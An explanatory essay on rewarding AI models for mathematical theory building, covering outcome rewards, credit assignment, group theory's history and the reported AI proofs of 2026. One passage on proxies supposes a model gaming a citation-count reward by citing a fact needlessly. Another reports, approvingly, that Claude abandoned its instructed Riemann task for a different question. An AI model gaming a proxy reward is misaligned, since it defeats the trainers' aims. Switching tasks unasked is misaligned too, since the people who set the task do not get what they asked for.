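# Can AI models learn to build mathematical theories without rewards along the way?

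## Theory building, theorem proving and how models are rewarded

Proving a theorem means finding a chain of logical steps that establishes a given statement. Theory building means developing the definitions, questions and connected results that organise a subject, with no single statement as the target. Mathematicians do both, often in the same paper. Researchers have trained AI models mostly to prove theorems, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that score higher. This works for proofs because a computer can check a finished proof and score it. Nobody has a comparable check for a theory, and it is not obvious what such a check would examine.

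### One theorem, two proofs

The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a small example of the difference. Take two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4², and the same thing happens every time. One proof multiplies everything out and regroups:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

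Anyone who knows school algebra can check this line, but it makes the fact look like an accident. The other proof starts with definitions. A Gaussian integer is a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Its norm is N(a + bi) = a² + b², so a number is a sum of two squares exactly when it is the norm of a Gaussian integer. A short calculation shows that norms multiply, N(αβ) = N(α)N(β). So if x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which proves the theorem.

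For proving this one theorem, the second route is if anything a waste of effort, since it sets up a new number system to save a line of algebra. It is valuable because of the other mathematics it makes possible. Number systems that extend the integers, and the symmetries of those systems, are now fundamental to number theory. Avigad treats understanding as the ability to do things with what one knows, and on that account a definition alone can be an achievement. For example, Riemann defined the complex zeta function and worked out some of its properties. Number theorists say that introducing it made it possible for Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, in 1896.

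The mathematician David Bessis gives a similar example from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Proving one of his theorems was straightforward, and so was stating it exactly. The hard part was sensing that some theorem of that sort ought to exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express.

### Which activity serves the other

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from about 2000, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians by which of two statements they agree with more. Theory-builders lean towards "the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better", and problem-solvers towards "the point of understanding mathematics is to become better able to solve problems". Examples are Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder who said he practically never began with a problem and moved around until questions emerged, and Paul Erdős,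 a problem-solver who left behind an enormous stock of problems. Gowers meant these labels to describe priorities, and thought it ridiculous to suppose that anyone does only one kind of work.

Gowers's essay is mainly a defence of combinatorics, a problem-solver's subject, but its best example blurs the line between solving problems and building theories. If every link between N points is coloured red or blue, Ramsey's theorem guarantees that, for large enough N, some k of the points have links of only one colour between them. R(k) is the smallest N for which this is guaranteed. Erdős proved that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2) by colouring the links at random and doing a short calculation. According to Gowers, the result is famous because it showed people that they could build things by random choice, which led to a whole style of argument, and not because it was difficult, had applications or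 settled a long-standing question. So the organising ideas in combinatorics are often loose principles that nobody states as theorems, which makes them even harder for a machine to check.

William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), put understanding first with much less qualification. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay tend to forget it was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's geometry as an example. Thurston attacked the popular picture in which mathematicians start from definitions and a ready-made list of questions, then search for deductions that answer them. That picture leaves out where the questions come from, and he thought it also mistakes the product of mathematics, which is understanding. He gave the example of people new to computers who print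 out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they wanted to understand something, not to have the list.

Thurston drew part of his evidence from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out, although he thought plenty of approachable questions remained. He blamed papers that were too forbidding to learn from and a shortage of theorems left for others to get credit for. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't separate the two causes. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* answered that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about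 extrapolating to the needs of others. Still, it is a case where mathematicians left a field even as the number of correct theorems in it grew.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Tao and 24 other Fields medallists called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers replied that mathematicians lie all along a spectrum between the two attitudes and that neither end is right.

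The right way to reward a model for building theories depends on what theories are for. If they exist to solve problems, one could in principle wait and score a theory by the problems it later helps to solve. If they exist to help people understand, the reward would have to measure people's understanding, which a program can only estimate.

### How a prover learns

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, describe the usual set-up for training a model to prove theorems. The model has a policy, its rule for choosing the next step; in a language model this amounts to a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. It receives a theorem statement x and writes an attempt y. A checker then returns the reward:

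R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise

The update comes next. In the method that He and colleagues study, the model makes a group of attempts at the same theorem, 32 in their experiments, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 32 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.125, so each success gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the text of the successes somewhat more likely and the text of the failures somewhat less likely, and moves on to other theorems. Every step in a successful attempt gets the same value, including steps that contributed nothing. Working out which steps contributed to the success is a separate problem called credit assignment.

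The checker is usually Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its main shared library of definitions and theorems is called Mathlib. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Formal Mathematics* (Poesia, 2026) treats proving in Lean as a game comparable to chess or Go. The position is the set of goals the player still has to prove, together with the facts available for proving them, and a move is a command that changes the position. In one example, the player must prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. A first move splits this into the case n = 0 and the step from each number to the next. For that step, Lean displays the available fact, 0 + n = n, and the remaining goal, 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. The player wins when no goals remain.

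This makes the reward easy to compute, because no person has to read anything. Human checking can be slow and inconclusive. Referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's computer-heavy proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) recounts how a large collaboration responded by writing a complete formal proof. The reward is also hard to game, since a persuasive paragraph with a gap earns nothing. He and colleagues call the verifier perfect, but Lean confirms only that y proves x as somebody wrote x in Lean, so a correct proof of a badly translated statement also earns 1. And Lean will accept a pointless definition as readily as it accepts the Gaussian integers. Both proofs of the two-squares theorem score 1, and the one without any theory is shorter.

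As of December 2026, models trained with rewards of this general kind prove theorems at the frontier of research. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean systems that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, and another that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At the start of August, an unreleased OpenAI model settled ten research problems on which the main result had not changed for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each cost under $2,000. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had not counted on seeing one of the ten solved in his lifetime. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid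 flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

When the reward comes only at the end, however, the model learns nothing from a theorem if all 32 attempts fail, because every rᵢ and therefore every Aᵢ is 0. For a model with a chance p of success on each attempt, this happens with probability (1 − p)³², or about 97% when p is one in a thousand. He and colleagues therefore trained mainly on about 10,000 statements that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already shown to be solvable, out of a collection of about 140,000.

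Even there, the standard method mostly made the model better at what it could already do. The trained model succeeded more often than the untrained one when given a few attempts per theorem, but less often when given hundreds, because training had reinforced common proofs and neglected rare ones. The researchers then gave smaller rewards for the most common correct proofs and changed some settings. In one pass over 9,600 training problems, that version solved 8,023, compared with 7,860 for the standard method and 7,707 for the untrained model. So a model can learn when only the end result is rewarded, provided it already succeeds occasionally.

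### Rewards of other kinds

The score R is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. For the two-squares theorem, R is 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. An intermediate reward is any score that arrives before the final result. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes one for programs that search for counterexamples in graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Given a conjecture that all graphs satisfy some inequality, the program scores each graph by how close it comes to violating the inequality, so it can distinguish near misses from hopeless cases during the search.

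An intrinsic reward is a score that an agent computes for itself without an outside goal, based on something like novelty or difficulty. For example, a model exploring the Gaussian integers might earn points for proposing a true statement about them that takes it many attempts to prove.

Trainers can also change the problems instead of the reward. A curriculum is a sequence of training problems in which each stage is within reach of a model that has learned the previous one. A trainer might first ask the model to write 65 as a sum of two squares, then to find the general rule for products, and then to determine which prime numbers are sums of two squares. A model that would fail every attempt at the last question can still earn some rewards on the earlier ones.

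All of this assumes that the score tracks what people want. Often the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. For example, one could measure the value of the Gaussian integers by counting how many later proofs cite the fact that norms multiply. The count would probably be informative until a model was rewarded for it, because the model would then get the same reward for citing the fact where no proof needs it. Mathematicians have relied on a proxy too. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a view now common among mathematicians, that proofs have always been a proxy for understanding and become a less valuable one once machines can produce them without understanding. Sanderson asks which proxies should replace proofs, and suggests giving academic credit for explanations that show why an argument is natural to try. Training a model also requires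 choosing a proxy, and it has to be one that a computer can evaluate.

Whether models can learn to build theories is therefore two questions. The first is whether a model can learn when it is rewarded only at a distant end. Intermediate rewards, intrinsic rewards and curricula are all attempts to help with that. The second is what the end would be. In theorem proving, somebody supplies x before training starts and R measures whether the model got there, but theory building has no such x. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI's progress forces mathematicians to think about their goals and values, which amounts to asking what counts as successful mathematics. Without some answer, a model could receive a sensible score at every step and still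 finish with a theory that nobody has any use for.

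## Group theory: why the worth of a theory is hard to reward

A group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in a row gives an operation in the collection, and each operation can be undone by one in the collection. The six ways of reordering three objects form a group, and so do the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians and physicists use groups wherever they study symmetry. Group theory is a useful test case because hardly anybody disputes its worth. If no reward function would have favoured it while people were building it, the prospects are worse for theories whose value is less obvious.

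### From Lagrange to quarks

Group theory grew largely out of a question about equations. Italian mathematicians of the Renaissance had found formulas like the quadratic formula for equations of degrees three and four, using only arithmetic and roots (square roots, cube roots and so on). Nobody could find one for degree five, the quintic. Let x be the statement that no such formula exists for the quintic, and let the reward R be 1 for a proof of x and 0 for anything else, as in the training of provers.

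In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked why the known methods worked. Suppose an equation of degree four has roots a, b, c and d. There are 24 ways to reorder them, but the expression ab + cd takes only three values under all 24: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. Those three values are the roots of a cubic equation, and one can work out its coefficients without knowing a, b, c or d. So anybody who can solve cubics can also solve equations of degree four. For the quintic, the same trick needs an expression in five roots that takes three or four values under the 120 reorderings, and it turns out that there isn't one. (Expressions with one or two values exist, but they don't help.)

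The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this history with Grant Sanderson in *Grant Sanderson* (July 2026). Sanderson, who had once spent a year studying Galois, thinks Lagrange was the first person to sense that a question about symmetry was the right way to study equations. But Lagrange neither found a formula nor proved that there was none, so R = 0. A reward for partial progress towards a formula would hardly have helped, because Lagrange had found that the best available method failed at degree five. He didn't quite have groups either. According to *The development of group theory*, in the University of St Andrews' online history of mathematics, MacTutor, he never combined one reordering with another.

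Paolo Ruffini published a proof of x in 1799. It had gaps, so a strict checker would have given it 0, although by 1802 Ruffini understood groups of permutations (reorderings) far better than Lagrange had. Niels Henrik Abel gave the first accepted proof in 1824, which would have received R = 1. According to MacTutor, Abel used existing ideas about permutations and added little new to group theory. So the first full reward in this history would have gone to a proof that did little for the theory, while Lagrange and Ruffini, who contributed more to it, would have received nothing.

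Évariste Galois asked the more detailed question of which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots. The fifth root of 2 solves the quintic t⁵ − 2 = 0, but t⁵ − t − 1 = 0 has no solution of that kind. Galois assigned each equation a group, the reorderings of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them, and found that the structure of this group determines whether the equation can be solved this way.

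He submitted versions of this work to the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1829, 1830 and 1831. The 1830 version disappeared after the Academy's secretary, Joseph Fourier, died. According to MacTutor's *Évariste Galois*, Siméon-Denis Poisson reported that the argument in the 1831 version was "neither sufficiently clear nor sufficiently developed to allow us to judge its rigour". The proof did have gaps, and Poisson encouraged Galois to publish a fuller account. Sanderson rightly describes the Academy as a verifier that returned a bad score, but that score was for the proof, and nobody was scoring the idea. Proving x would have earned no reward either, because Abel had proved it seven years earlier.

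Galois died after a duel in 1832, aged 20. His brother and a friend sent copies of his papers to Gauss and Jacobi, who left no recorded comment, and Joseph Liouville published them in 1846. The historian Ehrhardt (2010) points out that Liouville's edition corrected a few typographical errors but filled none of the gaps the Academy had complained about, yet commentators across Europe now took up the memoir. Nearly the same text was received very differently fifteen years apart. Liouville's name probably helped, and perhaps a major 1844 work by Augustin-Louis Cauchy did too, since it had made permutations a subject in their own right. A reward that imitated expert opinion would have depended heavily on the year the opinion came from.

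Even then, few people saw the importance of groups. According to MacTutor, Liouville missed it altogether. In 1854 Arthur Cayley defined groups abstractly, so that they no longer had to consist of permutations, but his papers had little impact until he returned to the subject in 1878. Camille Jordan did understand the significance of permutation groups, and in papers from 1865 to 1870 he proved general theorems about them, including one about how they break down into simpler pieces. Each of those theorems would score 1, like any other provable statement. Uses in physics took longer still. Sanderson gives the example of Murray Gell-Mann, who predicted quarks in the 1960s from a question about how certain groups break down.

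Galois's work was one of several origins of group theory. Leonhard Euler in 1761 and Gauss in 1801 had proved facts about remainders in division that mathematicians now read as facts about groups. August Möbius was classifying geometries by what their transformations leave unchanged, also without the concept of a group. Someone might well have arrived at groups without Galois, so it is hard to say how much credit his papers deserve for the theory's later success.

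### A check that takes a century

Patel concluded from this history that people can't easily train a model to do what they can't measure, because a benchmark and a training environment are much the same thing. By Patel's estimate, verifying that group theory was a productive concept would have meant waiting about a hundred years, for cryptography and modern physics. Sanderson agreed that the value of Galois's insight did not lie in any immediate use.

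The wait was a century if measured from Lagrange to Jordan, about 40 years from Poisson's report to Jordan, and nearly 200 years from Lagrange to quarks. Some theories are recognized as good much sooner. Sanderson mentioned general relativity, which people felt was a good theory right away.

Mathematicians also pursued these ideas long before their worth was established. Lagrange thought his question worth asking, Galois kept resubmitting his work, and Liouville worked through the notes Galois left at his death, though the two were strangers. They must have had some basis for judging the work worthwhile, and a reward function that captured it could score new work immediately. Patel expects AIs to make such judgments eventually, since humans do. But neither he nor Sanderson could say what that basis is, though Sanderson suggested rewarding proofs that need only small concepts.

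Tao is more doubtful that such a function exists. He told Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that whether an idea proves fruitful depends on the future and on what a culture happens to adopt. His example was base ten, which is not special as a number system but is extremely useful because everybody else uses it. Tao concluded that nobody can grade an achievement objectively in isolation, and that it may never be possible to train this by reinforcement learning, as one can for more localised problems.

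The decimal system seems a poor guide to group theory, though, because a concept's value is less likely to be an accident of adoption when mathematicians working on equations, numbers and geometry all move towards it. Tao's other example, Copernicus's model of the planets, is harder to answer. It was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, and Sun-centred models became more accurate than Ptolemy's only when Kepler introduced elliptical orbits. An intermediate reward for accuracy would have pushed astronomers back towards Earth-centred models.

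### Definitions, and the theorems that get the credit

In April 2026, Bessis argued that the mathematical profession rewards the wrong thing. Under its unwritten rules, he writes, definitions are "worth zero points" and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. His example is his own proof of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field, which permanently raised his standing. The proof's "magic ingredient" was Definition 9.3 in another of his preprints, which he never submitted to a journal. He calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the one who wrote the definition, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

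In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics* (2023), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson makes a similar case with Szemerédi's regularity lemma. Roughly, the lemma guarantees that one can divide the points of any large graph into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. Paulson considers the proof a straightforward mix of calculations and an induction, and thinks the genius is in the definitions it relies on.

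One of those definitions is the energy of a partition, a number with a fixed upper limit. Whenever a partition is not yet good enough, one can refine it so that the energy rises by at least a fixed amount. This can happen only finitely many times, so the process must stop at a good partition. Each refinement is easy to score by how much it raises the energy, but it is not clear what one would score before somebody had defined energy.

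Bessis and Paulson both picked examples that suit their arguments, whereas Erdős's lower bound for R(k) changed how people work in combinatorics without a comparable set of new definitions. Still, their examples show that a score for the theorem can fail to reflect where the difficulty was.

The scheme still worked tolerably well because, as Patel explains in summarising Bessis, whoever came up with a definition would probably also prove the theorem. Bessis was rewarded for Definition 9.3 through the credit he got for the theorem. In reinforcement learning terms, the definition was an early step in an attempt that ended with a score of 1. The scheme breaks down if a machine can prove the theorem without anybody needing the definition.

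### Getting the reward back to earlier steps

A final reward really can train a model to write a good definition much earlier on. Say an attempt consists of steps y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The policy π gives each step a probability that depends on the steps before it, and the probability of the whole attempt is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the attempt gets the value A, the algorithm moves the model's parameters in the direction

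A × (∇log π(y₁) + ∇log π(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇log π(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁))

Each ∇ term is the direction that most increases the probability of one step. If A is positive, every step becomes more likely, including a definition on the first line that only proves useful on the last. A step that makes no difference appears about equally often in successes and failures, so the changes to its probability cancel over many attempts. With only a few attempts, the changes that don't cancel add noise, which affects more steps when the attempts are longer.

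Failures are a bigger problem. In the group comparison that He and colleagues use, an attempt that went wrong only at the last step gets the same value as one that made no sense from the start. When all 32 attempts in a group fail, that value is 0, so even a near miss has no effect on the model.

Building a theory involves many choices, about which objects to study, which of their properties to name and what to ask about them. Suppose that a theory depends on ten such choices, that they are independent, and that a model gets each one right one time in five. The chance of getting all ten right is (1/5)¹⁰, or 1 in 9,765,625. In groups of 32, the model would go through about 305,000 groups on average before its first success, and learn nothing from any of the groups before it. If somebody could check each choice as the model made it, the model would need five tries per choice on average, or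 50 in all. Even one check halfway makes an enormous difference:

| When a check is available | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Only after all ten choices | 9,765,625 |
| After the fifth and the tenth | 6,250 |
| After every second choice | 125 |
| After every choice | 50 |

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe the same saving in the search for proofs. With b options at each of D steps, a brute-force search takes about b^D time. A program that searches forwards from what is known and backwards from the goal, and detects when the two searches meet, takes only about 2b^(D/2). For b = 5 and D = 10, that is again 6,250. But this method needs a goal to search backwards from.

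The example is simpler than any real case, where choices affect one another, there is usually more than one good theory to find, and a check that is often wrong could be worse than none. The odds also change as the model learns. A model that gets each choice right half the time will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, and one that gets each right four times in five will do so about once in nine. So a modest improvement on each choice, perhaps from practice on easier problems, can let the model earn the final reward often enough to learn from it.

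All of these figures depend on the model being able to try again. Patel thinks this matters as much to AI's progress in mathematics and coding as the ability to verify answers. A trainer can start hundreds of attempts from the same position and attribute any difference in the results to what the model did differently. This works for a proof in Lean but not for the reception of a theory, because nobody can rerun the nineteenth century 32 times with different definitions to see which ones lead to the theory of quarks.

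### What the final score would measure

Even if a trainer could wait two centuries and divide the credit perfectly among all the earlier steps, the trainer would still have to choose the final score. A prize for settling the quintic would go to Abel's proof. If the score counted uses in physics, group theory would score very little before the twentieth century and a great deal after it, so somebody would also have to choose a date. Expert opinion also varies with the date, as it did between 1831 and 1846. Thurston would presumably have wanted to know how much the theory helps people understand algebra, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

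The credit-assignment gap is the difficulty of getting a final reward back to the steps that earned it, and the specification gap is the lack of an agreed final score. Either can occur without the other. A prover working on a famous conjecture has an exact target but may never hit it, so it has only the credit-assignment gap. A model choosing among three equivalent definitions for a library has only the specification gap. It makes one choice and could be scored immediately, but people don't agree on what the score should be. Intermediate rewards and curricula could help the prover, but they can't help the other model until somebody decides what makes one definition better than another.

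Barkeshli and colleagues write that designers know what to optimise for most AI tasks, but not for mathematical discovery. They treat this specification gap, including how to reward a system for creating abstractions, as an open research problem. Rewarding correctness would not solve it, as their deliberately silly example shows. If a system joins every pair of true statements with "and", and keeps doing the same to the results, ten statements become roughly 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, all provable and none worth reading. Rewarding novelty would not help either, because every one of these statements is new.

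In Sanderson's more attractive version, a program extends its own copy of Mathlib for ten years without supervision. He would be very surprised if nothing interesting came of it. Lean would check every step for correctness, but it would not check whether a choice was right for the theory, as the checks that cut 9.8 million tries to 50 did. Sanderson accepts that the program would probably need a second model to judge which directions are useful. Somebody would then have to train that model, and for that they would need a way to tell which directions are useful.

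### Are good concepts just useful subgoals?

Patel also raised a reply that would make much of this unnecessary if it is right. People come up with general concepts while working on hard problems because the concepts help solve them. So a model rewarded only for solving hard problems should come up with such concepts too, and nobody would have to specify what a good theory is.

Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that the time to find a proof grows roughly as b^(αm), where m is the length of the shortest proof, b is the effective number of options per step and α is a constant of around 1. To find proofs twice as long, a system must square its search time. Extra computing power therefore adds little to the length of proof a system can find, and the main way forward is to shorten proofs by introducing abstractions. Human mathematics already relies heavily on abstractions. The longest proof in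 Mathlib in October 2025 had about 600 lines, but they found that it would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in Lean's basic terms, which is far too long to find by search.

The history of the quintic partly supports the reply. Abel's proof used Lagrange's idea of permuting the roots, so a reward for settling the quintic would have reinforced that idea. But Abel would have earned the full reward without the concept of a group, and the same reward would then have given nobody a reason to develop that concept. An outcome reward reinforces only as much theory as the problem needs, and settling the quintic did not need Galois's theory.

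A defender of the reply could say that the trainer set too narrow a problem. If the task were to determine, for any equation, whether arithmetic and roots will solve it, Abel's proof would not be enough, and Galois's groups would become the kind of subgoal that the reply predicts. This seems correct, but the trainer would then have to come up with the better question, and doing that was part of building the theory.

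A trainer could reward success on a whole class of problems, which would rely less on choosing a single question well. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest Diophantine equations, which must be solved in whole numbers. The trainer could generate an unlimited supply of them and reward a model for showing how to find the solutions of each, or for arguing that finding them is intrinsically hard. A concept that helped with thousands of equations would then bring far more reward than a trick that settled one. This scheme would probably have rewarded the development of group theory better than a prize for the quintic. It would still have undervalued the theory, because much of its use turned out to be in other subjects, including some, such as the physics of quarks, that nobody in 1831 could have included in the training problems.

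Sanderson's own answer to Patel was that it depends on how a model solves a problem. It might connect two existing fields, build a new theory, or produce a very long argument with no new ideas. The reply holds only if models often solve hard problems by building new theories, and the AI proofs of 2026 are the first substantial evidence on whether they do.

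## The AI proofs of 2026: did solving famous problems produce new theory?

If models invent concepts because they help solve hard problems, the results of 2026 should contain some new concepts. People had tried for decades to solve many of these problems with existing concepts and failed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

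At least one of the year's results is a clear example of connecting existing fields, one of Sanderson's three ways to solve a problem. It is harder to say whether any of the results built a new theory, mainly because nobody has read the best candidate in full.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. He took a square grid and rescaled it so that a distance that occurs unusually often became 1. For example, in a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edges has four others at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². By using numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. The unit distance conjecture was that no arrangement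 does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In mid-May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this, which means that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

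The model's counterexample uses algebraic number theory, the study of the Gaussian integers and larger number systems like them. Erdős's grid already relied on the simplest case, because the number of ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares depends on how 65 factors in the Gaussian integers. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that a specialist in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But these specialists had no particular reason to work on the problem, and most people who did work on it were trying to prove the conjecture.

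No specialist found the disproof in 80 years, though it is easy to say afterwards that one would have. Still, the disproof as described applies an existing theory in a new place and introduces no new definition. An outcome reward would have reinforced the decisions to look for a counterexample and to try algebraic number theory. Both are valuable habits for a researcher, and the essay accepts that they are forms of creativity. The disproof could become important, as Erdős's random colourings did, if combinatorialists copy its method over the next few years.

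The essay's other example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July. The conjecture concerned maps given by polynomials, such as one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It was that if a certain determinant built from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then polynomials can also undo the map. A map refutes this if its determinant is a nonzero constant and two inputs give the same output. The hard part was finding such a map among an enormous number of possibilities. However it was found, the counterexample is a formula that anybody can check without learning a new concept.

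### Half a step towards Riemann

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that Riemann used to study primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. These other zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread out. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them have real part ½.

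That month, a team at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude quickly gave up and worked on the percentage instead, raising it to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed, using 60 subordinate copies of itself to vet them. The staff did little more than offer encouragement. The Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

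This is stronger praise for the model's originality than the account of the unit distance disproof gives. Claude also switched to a different question from the one in its instructions, which the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland took as evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it. But number theorists had already been working on that question, and it suits a machine unusually well because progress can be measured by how much a proof raises the percentage, while few choices in building a theory can be measured that way.

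Maynard also thought there was no path from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros have real part ½ would not be enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small proportion could still be exceptions.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. They had also proved the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

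*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide linked to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. Let G(y) be a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to y, minus the expected value. If the hypothesis is true, the size of G(y) is always at most roughly a fixed multiple of √y. If some zero of the zeta function has a real part β greater than ½, the size of G(y) sometimes reaches about y^β, which is much larger.

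1. Build combinations of sums like G that stay below roughly √y at every point of a long window, from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes. This is the hard estimate.
2. Show that a zero with real part above ½ would push the sums past that limit somewhere in the windows. So there is no such zero.
3. Use a known symmetry. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line of real part ½, so if there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left either.

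Any new theory is therefore most likely to be in the estimate. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. To limit the number N of solutions to such an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero m times over at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m. A larger m gives a tighter limit, provided D doesn't grow as fast.

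Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so it wasn't clear how to do the same for ordinary primes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. They replaced repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates an extra repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians.

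The ingredients were not new. Besides theta lifts, the estimate uses Galois representations, which are distant descendants of the groups that Galois assigned to equations, and bounds from another established part of number theory. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Using theta lifts in such long chains does look new. In March, Tao had told Patel that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams notes that it is too early to say whether the proof provides either. From the outline, it looks more like a connection than a new type of mathematics, but an outline could easily omit an important definition.

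It is also hard to say whose ideas they were. Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogue, after which Claude far outpaced him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November, when the full proof was done. So OpenAI's AI-generated result became part of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within six weeks, whereas Galois's memoir took fifteen years to get into print. But OpenAI could hardly have rewarded its model for this use of the result, which depended on Alpöge seeing the connection to Stepanov's argument.

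### What specialists have said

No one has yet read the Riemann proof in full and given a verdict on it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist prominent in the Lean community: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks that the proof's code almost certainly contains a new connection between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but that no one knows where.

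*数学进入了一个新纪元* ("Mathematics has entered a new era"; 龙, 2026) reported the views of three less hopeful mathematicians within four days of the announcement. Maynard said that AI cannot create a whole new system from nothing, and compared it to a runner who covers the last short stretch of a race after people have run the rest. Xu Wenqiang of Tsinghua University said that AI can combine existing knowledge but has not had a revolutionary idea like Riemann's use of complex analysis to study primes. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist also at Tsinghua, said that AI cannot pose the central questions of a subject.

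Maynard and Xu may be right, but they were judging a proof that mathematicians could not yet follow in detail, as Maynard acknowledged in another interview. Yau told 杨 (2026), in *AI证明了黎曼猜想，丘成桐等数学家如何回应*, that machines are much better at solving problems than at asking questions, and that the questions they now ask are not important. His point doesn't depend on the details of the Riemann proof, and the proof is no evidence against it, since Riemann posed the question and Alpöge chose to work on it.

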